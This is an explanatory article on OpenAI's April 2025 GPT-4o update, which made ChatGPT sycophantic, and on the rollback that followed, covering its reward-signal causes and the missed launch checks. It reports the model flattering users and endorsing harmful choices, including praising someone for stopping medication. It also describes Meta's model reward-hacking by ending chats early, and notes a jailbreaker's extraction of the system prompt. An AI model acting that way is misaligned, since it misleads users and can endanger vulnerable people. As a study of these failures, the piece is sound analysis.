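# The GPT-4o sycophancy rollback of April 2025: what users noticed and what they missed

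## What happened to ChatGPT in April 2025?

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default language model. The updated model flattered users, praising poor ideas as brilliant and encouraging questionable plans. Over the following weekend, many users posted its replies on social media to complain about or mock them, and on Monday 28 April OpenAI began to withdraw the update. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a statement OpenAI published on 29 April.

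The withdrawal restored the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had released on 27 March. That version had the same fault, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had complained about its flattery.

### Sycophancy as a disposition

Sycophancy in a chatbot is a tendency to seek the user's approval through flattery, agreement or validation at the expense of honest judgment. Some researchers define it more narrowly. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, quotes a paper co-written by the Stanford researcher Sanmi Koyejo, which describes models that "sacrifice truthfulness for user agreement". That definition fits a model that drops a correct answer as soon as the user objects, but it fits less well when a reply encourages a rash decision without saying anything false. OpenAI described its own faulty update more broadly. Its longer follow-up account of 2 May, *Expanding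 on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), lists validating doubts, fuelling anger, urging impulsive actions and reinforcing negative emotions alongside flattery.

Sycophancy includes both obsequiousness (open flattery and eagerness to please) and uncritical agreement (supporting the user's view without questioning it). The two often occur together, but a reply can endorse a bad plan in a sober tone. Anyone can see obsequiousness in the text, but readers will notice uncritical agreement only if they have some idea of what an honest reply would have said.

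Sycophancy is also a tendency across many conversations, so no single reply can prove it. Suppose a user submits an essay and ChatGPT calls it excellent. The praise is empty only if the model would have said the same about a bad essay, and the user can't tell that from one answer about one essay. When Goldman asked ChatGPT for feedback on ideas for an outline, it called her material "amazing" and "a game-changer". She admits that she enjoyed this until she began to wonder whether ChatGPT would ever tell her that her ideas were second-rate.

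OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published description of how its models should behave, already had a rule against sycophancy when the update was released. The edition then in force was dated 11 April, two weeks earlier. Its section "Don't be sycophantic" says that on factual questions, the facts in an answer should not change with the user's phrasing or stated opinion. On matters of taste, and especially when users ask for criticism of their work, it says the assistant should be a "firm sounding board" and not "a sponge that doles out praise".

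The worked examples in that section show how mild a violation can be. In one, a user shares a haiku about a late-night McDonald's meal in a hotel room. The poem doesn't follow the traditional pattern of five, seven and five syllables. One reply praises the poem and its choice of details, calling it "simple but evocative". OpenAI marks this reply as a violation because it never mentions the syllables. The reply that OpenAI approves is just as warm and much longer. It suggests adding a sensory detail and mentions the syllable pattern, while assuring the user that a modern haiku may depart from it. Few people who got the first reply would have recognized it as flattery.

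In another example, the user pastes in a definition of the US Electoral College and says it seems "kind of bad". OpenAI rejects a reply that agrees and argues that the definition is bad. The approved reply calls the definition accurate and short, then lists what a fuller one might include. The rejected reply contains no flattery, and some of its criticism is fair. One would have to ask again with the opposite remark and compare the answers to find out whether the user's remark caused the criticism.

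That kind of comparison is the general way to detect a disposition, but ordinary users seldom make it. The company can run the same prompts through a model thousands of times. A user has a handful of conversations, each on a different subject, and can learn more only by seeing the replies other people got. Sycophancy is subtle in the sense that detecting it generally requires comparing replies, but it can still be strong enough to make single replies ridiculous, as happened in April 2025.

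### How OpenAI changes a model

GPT-4o appeared in May 2024 and remained ChatGPT's default for 451 days, until GPT-5 replaced it in August 2025. That was longer than any other default, excluding the original ChatGPT model, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), a study of the users who later campaigned to keep GPT-4o. By May 2025, OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, all aimed at personality and helpfulness. Someone who opened the app on 23 April and again on 26 April was therefore talking to two different models under the same name, without having chosen either.

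Each update came out of a new round of post-training, the stage that turns a general text-predicting model into an assistant. OpenAI says engineers first train the base model on a broad set of ideal replies, some written by people and some by existing models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies to a prompt, the training system scores them, and the model is adjusted to make higher-scoring kinds of reply more likely and lower-scoring kinds less likely. OpenAI combines several of these scores, called reward signals, for correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with the Model Spec, whether users like the reply, and other qualities. The choice of signals and the weight of each shape the model's behaviour. If one signal favours flattering replies and carries enough weight, repeated scoring will train the model to flatter users even if nobody instructs it to.

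OpenAI runs several kinds of checks before a launch, two of which matter most here. In an A/B test, it gives a small number of users the new version and compares their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between side-by-side replies, and patterns of use with those of users on the old version. In what it informally calls a "vibe check", experienced staff talk with the model and judge how it comes across.

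A company can also alter a chatbot much more quickly by rewriting its system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the company places before every conversation, normally out of the user's sight. The prompt is ordinary text, so new wording can be in use the same night. Training is slower and goes deeper because it changes the model's weights, the numbers from which every reply is computed. OpenAI used both methods in the last days of April.

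### From the March version to the April version

The events of April 2025 began with a GPT-4o update on 27 March, which OpenAI staff called GG. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the running list of changes on its help pages, describe the updated model as feeling "more intuitive, creative, and collaborative", writing cleaner code and following instructions more closely. Under a heading about "fuzzy" improvements, they add that early testers found the model better at understanding what they meant, and that it used fewer emojis.

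The announcement did not mention flattery. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison was frustrated because the only release notes he could find were a single tweet. In *GPT-4o got another update in ChatGPT*, Willison (2025) observed that the update looked significant, since it had just reached second place on LM Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes. Some users remarked on the March version's manner in the following weeks, but there was no outcry like the one in April.

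OpenAI released the April version, which its staff called HH, four weeks later. It had done well with users in the A/B test, although some of the company's own expert testers felt that something was slightly off. The rollout started on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday 25 April. Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025) reproduces Altman's announcement on X that Friday, which said the company had "improved both intelligence and personality". The release notes list better timing in saving memories and stronger problem-solving in science and mathematics. Only one sentence covers the model's manner, and it says that "subtle changes to the way it responds" made the model more proactive and better at steering conversations towards productive outcomes.

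Altman made the first admission the same day, when he wrote "yeah it glazes too much" on X and promised a fix. "Glaze" is internet slang for heaping praise on someone. PC Gamer's *ChatGPT's latest build is such a pathological ass-kisser* (2025) dates the post to 25 April. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025), which began as an ordinary launch report on 26 April, already included the remark alongside the claims of improvement. So the head of the company knew on the first day of full release that the model flattered too much, though his wording suggests that he saw this as a minor flaw to fix in a later update. The estimate of how serious it was changed over the next two days.

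### The weekend of 26 and 27 April

Complaints multiplied on Saturday and Sunday. *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT’s ‘annoying’ new personality* (Nolan, 2025) reported that users posted screenshots on X and Reddit, including one in which GPT-4o encouraged a person who claimed to be a god and a prophet. According to OpenAI, staff spent the two days after the rollout monitoring early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, and by Sunday it was clear to them that the model was falling short of expectations.

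*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reports that the company had decided by Sunday to drop HH and go back to GG. If so, OpenAI made that decision about two days after the update had reached everyone, and before it had said anything publicly about a rollback.

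On Sunday 27 April, Altman wrote on X that "the last couple of" GPT-4o updates had made the personality "too sycophant-y and annoying", even though parts of it were very good. He said fixes would follow, some that day and some during the week. The date comes from Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025) and matches VentureBeat's report of Monday 28 April (2025), which places the post late the night before.

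The first fix, made that night, was a change to the system prompt. OpenAI did not publish the wording, but a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator had coaxed the model into revealing its instructions before and after the change. *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) sets the two texts side by side. The old prompt instructed the model to adapt to the user's tone and preference over the course of the conversation. It included the line "Try to match the user's vibe" and called for natural conversation and genuine curiosity. The new prompt replaced those lines with instructions to engage "warmly yet honestly" and to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". It also called for professionalism and for honesty that would represent OpenAI well.

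It was tempting to conclude that the line about matching the user's vibe had caused the whole trouble, and an OpenAI employee had given some grounds for thinking so. Aidan McLaughlin, who worked on the design of the company's models, wrote on Monday that OpenAI had launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects" and had since found an antidote, as VentureBeat reported. Willison at first read the comparison the same way. He later added a correction: OpenAI had confirmed that the phrase was not the cause, and other observers believed it had been in the prompt for much longer than the April version had existed. The new wording was a stopgap to hold the flattery down while the company replaced the model. (OpenAI's comment on the phrase also lends some support to the leaked text, which would otherwise rest on Pliny's word.)

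The correction fits what is known about training and prompts. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, argued in a remark reported by The Decoder on 29 April that once a company has tuned a model to be sycophantic, the behaviour is in the weights and a prompt change cannot simply turn it off. McLaughlin claimed only that GPT-4o "should be slightly better" after the change. If the prompt had been the real source of the problem, a better prompt would have fixed it, and OpenAI would not have needed to withdraw the model.

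### The rollback

On Monday 28 April, the teams responsible for ChatGPT met in an improvised war room at OpenAI's offices in San Francisco. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that he remembered thinking, "We need to solve it frickin' quickly". The rollback began the same day.

OpenAI still had the earlier model, so it did not need to retrain one. It had to move the traffic of hundreds of millions of users from one set of weights to another, and it did so over about 24 hours to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults. Free users were switched first. On Tuesday 29 April, Altman wrote that the update was "100% rolled back for free users" and that he hoped paying users would follow later that day. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025) quotes his post in full. OpenAI's release notes for the same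 day attribute the reversal to "overly agreeable responses (sycophancy)".

The April version ran for all ChatGPT users with its original system prompt for roughly two days, from Friday until late on Sunday. It then ran with the corrected prompt for another day or two, depending on whether the user had a paid account.

OpenAI published its first proper statement that Tuesday. It conceded that the update had been "overly flattering or agreeable" and said it had focused too much on short-term feedback, which had pushed GPT-4o towards replies that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". The company promised to revise its training and system prompts, let more users try models before launch, and offer a choice of default personalities. Willison thought the post relatively thin.

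OpenAI's account of 2 May was much more detailed and clearly attributed the problem to training. OpenAI wrote that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, these changes had weakened the main signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. The company called this an early assessment. It also admitted that it had communicated poorly. Because it had expected "a fairly subtle update", it had not announced the change proactively, and its release notes had said too little. Altman's post and the brief entry of 25 April were announcements of sorts, but neither gave users any reason to watch for a change in how readily the model agreed with them.

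Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, was troubled by the model's conflict with the company's own rule against sycophancy, which was already stated plainly in the Model Spec. He told Goldman the day before the rollback that OpenAI had trained and released a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it". In its statement of 2 May, OpenAI also acknowledged that stating its goals was not enough without strong tests of whether a model met them.

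### Which version came back

In its statements of 29 April and 2 May, OpenAI described the model it had restored in vague, reassuring terms and did not name it. The first statement refers to "an earlier version with more balanced behavior", and the second to "more balanced responses" and, further down, the "previous" version. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the model was GG, the update of 27 March, and that OpenAI went back no further because it did not want to lose that update's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

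This was one of the versions that Altman had complained about two days earlier. He had written of "the last couple of" updates, by which he almost certainly meant those of 27 March and 25 April. They were the two most recent GPT-4o updates in the release notes at that point, and the only entry between them, on 16 April, concerns o3 and o4-mini. Hill and Valentino-DeVries read the remark in the same way and count GG among the sycophantic versions. "More balanced" was probably true in comparison with HH, but it left out that the chief executive had just called this version too sycophantic as well.

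It is hard to establish how much the March and April versions differed, because there is no permanent public copy of either. When OpenAI released the March version, it also gave outside developers access under a label that always pointed to the newest ChatGPT model, and said that a fixed, dated copy would follow within weeks. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* notes that none had appeared by the summer of 2026. The most recent dated copy of GPT-4o is still the one from November 2024. Researchers who want to compare the two versions must therefore work from tests and transcripts made at the time.

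The March version was again the model most people got when they opened ChatGPT. Altman had said on 29 April that the company was working on additional fixes to the model's personality. OpenAI's release notes list one further change to GPT-4o between that day and the release of GPT-5 in August. On 12 May, OpenAI edited the model's system instructions so that it would call the image generator when a user asked for a picture.

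## Why did OpenAI's own tests let the update through?

OpenAI ran four kinds of checks on the April version before launch, and only the hands-on test by its own staff found anything wrong. The company released the model anyway, because users in the A/B test had liked it. That result was weaker evidence than it looked, because the test measured users' approval, which OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn.

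### How thumbs data tipped the balance

OpenAI blamed several changes for weakening its primary reward signal, including the new thumbs signal, work on memory and fresher data. The company believes thumbs data probably added to the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. It did not say what the primary signal measures or how much weight each signal carried. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the teams that analysed HH after the launch concluded more bluntly that OpenAI had given too much weight in training to the exchanges that users liked.

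During training, the model writes new replies that no user has rated, so OpenAI needs a way to predict their ratings. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, infers that the company built a separate reward model to predict whether a reply would get a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A standard reward model learns from pairs of replies in which a person has picked the better one, whereas a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates a single reply. In a podcast episode released in July (OpenAI, 2025), Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, said that OpenAI trains the model to respond in ways that would get more thumbs-ups, and that with the wrong balance this can make it more sycophantic.

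These ratings tend to favor flattery because the person giving them usually has a stake in the answer. Lambert cites John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who thinks sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the reply. A thumbs-down on code that doesn't run is good evidence that the code is bad, but when users give a thumbs-up to praise for their business plan, it shows that they enjoyed the praise. They may not learn for months whether the plan was any good.

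Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan and the model writes two replies, one candid and one flattering. Each reply gets a score between 0 and 1 on the primary signal and another on the thumbs signal. For each reply, the training system multiplies each score by its signal's weight and adds the results, so the weights can determine which reply gets the higher total.

| Illustrative reply | Primary signal | Thumbs signal | Total at weights 0.8 and 0.2 | Total at weights 0.5 and 0.5 |
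|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Flattering | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.70 |

The candid reply scores higher overall when most of the weight is on the primary signal, but the flattering reply scores higher when the weights are equal. The order flips when the primary weight falls below 0.625, because the candid reply is ahead by 0.3 on the primary signal and behind by 0.5 on thumbs, and at that weight the two gaps cancel out (0.3 × 0.625 = 0.5 × 0.375). The candid reply's lead on the primary signal is the same in both columns. Adding weight to other signals is enough to reduce the primary signal's influence, even if the primary signal itself doesn't change.

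The flipping point depends on the ratio of the two gaps, not their size, so milder flattery can also win. A third reply might be nearly as candid as the first but open with a compliment, and score 0.78 on the primary signal and 0.5 on thumbs. At the original weights of 0.8 and 0.2, its total is 0.724, which narrowly beats the candid reply. So even a small weight on thumbs could teach a model some flattery, and a large one would teach it much more. These numbers are made up, but the same would hold wherever a compliment barely lowers the scores on the other signals. Training repeats the comparison many thousands of times, so the effect of even a narrow lead accumulates.

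### An experiment at Meta

OpenAI published no figures, but researchers at Meta ran much the same experiment and did. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used the heart emoji that people can attach to replies from the Meta AI chatbot. They trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which replies would get a heart. Then they trained three versions of a Llama model that differed only in how much this signal counted. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 in all three, and the weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. At the highest setting, helpfulness fell from 70% of the total weight to about 54%, although its own number had not changed. (The match with the invented example isn't exact, since each of Meta's signals scored replies to its own set of prompts.)

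In an A/B test with at least a million prompts for each version, the rate of hearts rose by 9.7% at the middle setting and by 28% at the highest. Average helpfulness scores fell by 4% and 16% respectively, and safety scores also fell. When Han and colleagues read the replies, the most visible change was a more positive and "bubbly" tone. The largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to receive one. The most heavily trained version learned to say goodbye to people who had not finished talking. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means raising the score without doing what it was supposed to measure.

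Only about one message in a thousand got a heart at first, so the 28% rise took hearts from about 1,000 to 1,280 per million messages, while the tone changed for everyone. Thumbs may be more common on ChatGPT, but the few people who rate replies can still shape the model that everyone else uses.

### Memory, earlier feedback and the system prompt

The evidence on memory is weaker. ChatGPT's memory feature lets the model draw on facts about the user and on past conversations. OpenAI had seen it make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Lambert points out that this is hard to test, because a company would have to invent a range of users, each with a history. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, gave memory a larger role. In posts reported by The Decoder, he wrote that the original plan had been to show people the profiles the feature built of them,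 but that users were outraged by entries such as "has narcissistic tendencies". By his account, the company hid the profiles and trained the model to flatter, which would make sycophancy a deliberate choice. But Parakhin did not work at OpenAI, and nothing in the company's accounts or later news reporting supports that sequence of events.

It is also unclear how new this use of feedback was. Simon Willison, commenting on OpenAI's 2 May account, was surprised that the company had collected thumbs data for a couple of years but apparently never used it this way before. Yet three days earlier, OpenAI's first statement had described thumbs feedback as an ordinary part of how it teaches its models. *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025) reproduces a *Wall Street Journal* report by Sam Schechner and colleagues that helps to explain this. People involved in training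 told the *Journal* that GPT-4o had learned from users' choices between pairs of replies, which ChatGPT collected millions of times a day. OpenAI called the method LUPO internally, for "local user preference optimization".

Early versions of GPT-4o trained heavily in this way showed little improvement on internal tests of science or reasoning. They did far better than expected on LM Arena, the public leaderboard, and one person who worked on the model described the effect on daily use as a "'wow' bump". Engineers kept relying on the method in later updates, although some staff warned that overusing it could make the model unsafe. If this account is right, OpenAI added thumbs data to a model it had already trained to win user approval. That would also help explain why the March version flattered people before the thumbs data was added.

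The first explanation from inside the company was a post by Aidan McLaughlin blaming the system prompt. OpenAI later corrected this explanation, and other staff soon pointed to training instead. VentureBeat (2025) reported that Will Depue, a member of the technical staff, blamed short-term user feedback. Within hours of the rollback, Joanne Jang, the head of the Model Behavior team, told Reddit users that overweighting thumbs-ups had been a mistake and that system prompts were too blunt a tool for steering this kind of behaviour. But the system prompt explanation persisted. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), published at the end of July, quotes McLaughlin's post without the correction.

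### What each check could see

OpenAI first ran offline evaluations, which score a model's answers to fixed sets of prompts. These covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. The results for HH looked good, including those on behaviour, but none of OpenAI's pre-launch evaluations measured sycophancy. A model could do well on tests of mathematics and pleasant writing while still praising every plan it saw.

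This gap in testing is hard to excuse, since OpenAI's own Model Spec had a section on sycophancy. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, and Georgetown Law lists two sets of test questions that anyone could download. OpenAI was working on its own tests but had not finished them, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. The company was also researching emotional reliance and mirroring (when a model copies the user), but none of this research was part of the launch process yet.

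A sycophancy test might not have stopped the launch. Steven Adler, who once led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, writes in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* that the company should certainly have tested for sycophancy, and then asks what the tests would have shown. A score is hard to interpret without a point of comparison, and the natural one was the March version, which was also sycophantic. Someone would also have had to decide in advance what score was bad enough to hold back a release. OpenAI already ran some tests for hallucination and deception, but it used them mostly to track progress over time, not to block launches.

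The safety evaluations could block a launch, but they didn't test for sycophancy. Most of them concerned direct harm by a malicious user. Others tested answers in high-stakes situations, such as conversations about suicide or health. OpenAI also checks whether models that might be at the frontier of capability would help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. In a typical sycophantic exchange, the user means no harm and makes no dangerous request for the model to refuse.

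Georgetown Law discusses the failure alongside a wider loss of safety staff at OpenAI and cites a *Financial Times* report, from two weeks before the launch, that the company had cut the time and resources for safety testing. Both may reflect the company's priorities, but they explain less about this update, because more time spent on tests for bioweapons or malicious users would not have revealed the flattery.

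The A/B test was the only check that involved ordinary users. Engineers had made many slightly different versions of the April update, and they gave the handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety to small groups of users. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the replies of one version, HH, and were more likely to come back to it each day.

The evidence from these measures overlaps. The thumbs ratings in the A/B test were also a training signal for the model being tested, and if the *Journal*'s sources are right, so were the side-by-side choices. Return visits are closely related to thumbs ratings. Han and colleagues found that when the share of thumbs-ups among a new user's ratings was ten percentage points higher, the user's odds of still using Meta AI in the second week were 5% higher. A model that has learned to please people will tend to do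 well on all three measures, whether or not its advice has improved. Picking the best-liked of several candidate models then selects for pleasing people again.

Meta's researchers scored helpfulness separately, so they could see that it fell as the model got more hearts. OpenAI had no separate score for candour. Its A/B test measured how much people liked the replies, and each person saw only their own conversations.

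The Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone and knows the Model Spec well, carried out the remaining check, the vibe check. The team could compare what the model did with what it should have done, which no other check attempted on this point. HH seemed wrong to them because it was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language.

### How the A/B result won

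OpenAI says it had to choose between launching an update that had done well in evaluations and an A/B test, and holding it back because some testers had a bad feeling about it. It launched the update and later called this "the wrong call". Neither OpenAI nor the reporters have named the person who approved the release, and Georgetown Law lists that among its open questions.

Lambert finds the decision easy to understand. Lambert estimates that a launch like this involves hundreds of measurements, and nearly all of them were favourable. AI researchers build their careers on improving measurable scores, and they know that new models often feel odd in ways that turn out not to matter. With so many measurements, it is easy to forget that something may not have been measured.

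Many people in Lambert's circles suspected that OpenAI had made the model flattering on purpose and withdrew it only because of the reaction. Lambert rejects this, saying that increasing user retention is not remotely on the minds of the people who train models' behaviour. That may be true of the trainers, but it is harder to believe of the company. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by April 2025 the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT each day or week had become an important measure for the product team under Nick Turley. People familiar with the matter told the *Journal* that staff could track GPT-4o's contribution to daily use on internal dashboards and heard about it in company meetings. This doesn't show that anyone wanted flattery, but it suggests why there would have been a strong case for releasing a model that brought people back.

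Accounts differ on how specific the testers' warning was. OpenAI wrote on 2 May that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing. It said that some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style, and that some felt the model was slightly off. In November, Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported, citing three employees, that the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy in HH. They place the channel before the launch but give no date for it.

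Many companies might make the mistake of overruling testers who felt only a vague unease. If the testers had named the problem, OpenAI's decision is harder to excuse, because it overruled a specific warning about behaviour that its own published rules forbid.

Both accounts could be literally true. A Slack conversation need not count as a flag raised "as part of" a formal test, and OpenAI admitted in the same passage that it had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. Both sides also had reasons to shade their accounts, since OpenAI was writing in the week of an embarrassment and the employees spoke months later, when families had begun to sue the company and nobody would have wanted to be among those who had missed the problem. But three people independently recalling a dedicated channel is fairly strong evidence, and complaints about over-the-top validation are complaints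 about sycophancy, whatever word the testers used. Most likely, the team knew what was wrong and OpenAI's wording made the warning sound vaguer than it was.

### What OpenAI promised on 2 May

The most important of the commitments that OpenAI made on 2 May answers the launch decision directly. The company said it would treat problems of behaviour, including personality, reliability, deception and hallucination, as reasons to block a launch. It would do so on the strength of proxy measurements or testers' judgment, even when the A/B results looked good. It also promised to:

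- add tests for sycophancy to the launch process, and check more widely whether models follow the Model Spec
- give more weight to hands-on testing, and improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests
- let volunteers try some models in an "alpha" phase before release
- announce even subtle updates, with an explanation of their known limitations.

These are mostly promises about catching a bad model, and OpenAI said much less about how it would avoid training one. On 29 April it had promised to revise how it collects and uses feedback, and to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. It did not say in either statement that it would stop using thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward.

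Several critics objected to training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who welcomed the candour of the second statement, wanted OpenAI to use the ratings only to assess models and never to train them. Emmett Shear, who was briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive in 2023, argued that the problem would return as long as the reward came from users. He thought that any training signal encourages models to cheat, which does little damage on a mathematics problem but teaches them to manipulate people when the signal is user ratings. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, thought that including thumbs-ups at all was risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. Adler's complaint was about the lack of tests. He was glad that OpenAI had admitted to having none for sycophancy, and hoped it would now write tests for every goal in the Model Spec.

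There is a case for keeping the ratings, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, as OpenAI says, and dropping them would discard reports of real failures. Meta's middle setting brought more hearts and made replies only modestly less helpful, which Han and colleagues considered a healthy balance. But the share of replies containing "bye" still rose from 0.7% to 2%. Lowering the weight makes the side effects smaller and harder to see, but it may not remove them.

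Aiming for long-term satisfaction might not solve the problem either, because OpenAI would have to measure it, and the usual measure is whether people come back. On the podcast, Turley said that OpenAI does not try to maximize the time people spend in ChatGPT but does care whether they return after three months, which he takes as a sign of value. Users of HH were already returning more often. Some of them might realize within three months that the praise was empty, but people also return to things simply because they enjoy them.

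Georgetown Law noted that by July OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone outside the company to verify them. OpenAI later told the *Journal* that it had adjusted its training to keep user feedback from having too much influence, but it continued to use user ratings. In early December 2025, as Google's Gemini gained ground, Sam Altman declared a "code red" and told staff in a memo to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". According to Low's copy of the report, Altman gave first place on LM Arena as an example of what this should achieve.

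## What made this flattery so easy to notice and share?

After the release, people posted and compared the April version's replies on X and Reddit, where strangers could judge them at a glance. Many of the replies were ridiculous, and a few looked dangerous.

### The examples that spread

Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a user who mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". A Reddit user who pitched a business selling "shit on a stick" got a far longer answer. According to the post's title, ChatGPT called the idea genius and advised putting $30,000 into it. Willison (2025) called this his favourite example and quotes several paragraphs of the reply. It describes the plan as "performance art disguised as a gag gift", credits the user with thinking through production, safety and marketing, and calls a product named "Personalized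 Piles" pure genius.

Josh Whiton, a self-described "AI philosopher", sent GPT-4o a badly misspelled request for an IQ estimate. It began "whut wud u says my iq is frum our conversasions", according to *ChatGPT Is Glazing Too Much*, an issue of the AI Synthesizer newsletter. VentureBeat reports that GPT-4o put Whiton "easily in the 130–145 range" and added that a comparison with most people "almost insults the quality of mind you're aiming to develop". Only about one person in 44 scores 130 or more.

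In two darker examples, both involving medication, ChatGPT wrote that it was proud of the user. VentureBeat reproduces one from AI Safety Memes, an X account that often criticizes AI. In the prompt, the writer says they have stopped taking medication and left their family, who were supposedly sending radio signals through the walls. GPT-4o praised the writer's strength and courage and wrote "good for you".

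The other example came from a Reddit user who reported telling ChatGPT about stopping medication and going through a spiritual awakening. According to CNN (2025), ChatGPT replied, "I am so proud of you. And — I honor your journey." OpenAI declined to comment on this case, according to Gerken's BBC report, *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled*. In SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to make ChatGPT less creepy* (2025), the user announces a plan to stop, while in CNN's version the user has already stopped. The difference matters because praise for a plan might influence whether the person carries it out.

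Other screenshots showed ChatGPT endorsing odd behaviour without much flattery. One user claimed to have saved a toaster from a runaway trolley by sacrificing three cows and two cats. ChatGPT answered that the choice was not "wrong", just "revealing". Gerken also mentions a screenshot in which ChatGPT reportedly praised someone for getting angry at a person who asked for directions.

### Staged tests and ordinary use

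Several of these prompts were plainly staged. The cereal question was a joke, Whiton's spelling was deliberate, and the toaster story was not meant to be believed. Some of the alarming cases were staged too. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, recounts a test reported by Bloomberg in which a user feigned an eating disorder, asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger, and got them. Wilkins, in *AI Brown-Nosing Is Becoming a Huge Problem for Society*, describes a Seattle musician who pretended to be having a paranoid break and claimed that pop singers were sending coded messages in their lyrics. ChatGPT answered "you are not crazy". Wilkins was writing two weeks after the update and does not date the conversation, so the musician may have been using either the April or the March version.

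A staged prompt is still evidence about the model, which receives the same text whether or not the user is sincere. But some prompts provide stronger evidence than others. A person asked about a soggy cereal café might well play along, so a cheerful answer to an obvious joke is weak evidence of how ChatGPT would treat a real business plan. Playing along with someone who describes radio signals in the walls is much harder to defend, because the harm could be so serious if the person means it. A staged test can't show that someone who really believed this received such a reply and acted on it.

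Other examples seem to have come from ordinary use. On 26 April, a Reddit user posted a reply that began "Dude. You just said something deep". Tangermann's *OpenAI Says It's Identified Why ChatGPT Became a Groveling Sycophant* quotes a nearly identical reply, probably from the same post, along with the user's reaction, "Oh God, please stop this". Goldman's complaint about praise for an outline also came from experience. Another Reddit user, DepthHour1669, described a friend who had been asking ChatGPT for help with a relationship. According to the post, the chatbot used to be good at this, but now it told the friend that every negative thought was correct and that the couple should break up.

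Some cases could belong to either group. The news reports don't establish whether the person on the spiritual journey had really stopped taking medication, or whether the person who claimed to be a god and a prophet meant it. The "shit on a stick" pitch was surely not a serious investment proposal, but its author had put some work into it.

Know Your Meme, an encyclopedia of internet jokes, recorded the response to several posts in *What's With All The Jokes About GPT-4o 'Glazing' Its Users?* (2025) and in a companion entry, *GPT-4o Glazing Users*. The figures below are rounded down.

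| Posted | Content | Kind | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 April, Reddit | GPT-4o calls a user's remark deep | Apparently ordinary use | 26,000 upvotes in two days |
| 26 April, X | GPT-4o tells a user "you're grilling on the surface of the sun" | Apparently ordinary use | 7,000 likes in a day |
| 27 April, X | A meme based on the film *I, Robot* | Joke | 21,000 likes in a day |
| 27 April, X | GPT-4o compliments a user who has pointed out its sycophancy | Test | 18,000 likes in a day |
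| 27 April, X | A user claims to have received glowing feedback on an intimate photo | Joke | 7,000 likes in a day |

Know Your Meme's selection includes none of the business, IQ or medication examples. The press preferred the extreme cases, while the most upvoted post in the table shows an irritation that any user might have run into that weekend. But the selection isn't systematic, and Reddit upvotes aren't comparable with likes on X. Upvotes and likes also measure how many readers enjoyed a post, not how many noticed the flattery in their own conversations.

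Nobody seems to have published a total for posts or searches about the flattery in April, and Know Your Meme lists search interest as unavailable. *AI Sycophancy* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) has the largest collection of user discussions, with 3,600 Reddit posts and about 140,000 comments, but it starts in July 2025. How much each feature helped the story spread therefore has to be inferred from the examples.

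### Why one screenshot was often enough

It is usually hard to judge a model by one reply, but the April examples used questions with obvious answers. Readers could tell that ChatGPT was too enthusiastic about a bad business plan without seeing how it responded to a good one. Noshin and colleagues found Reddit users testing ChatGPT in the same way later in the year. One user gave it weak business logic, and it supported every suggestion. Another played an unstable person berating someone, and then got ChatGPT to praise the character as collected and sharp.

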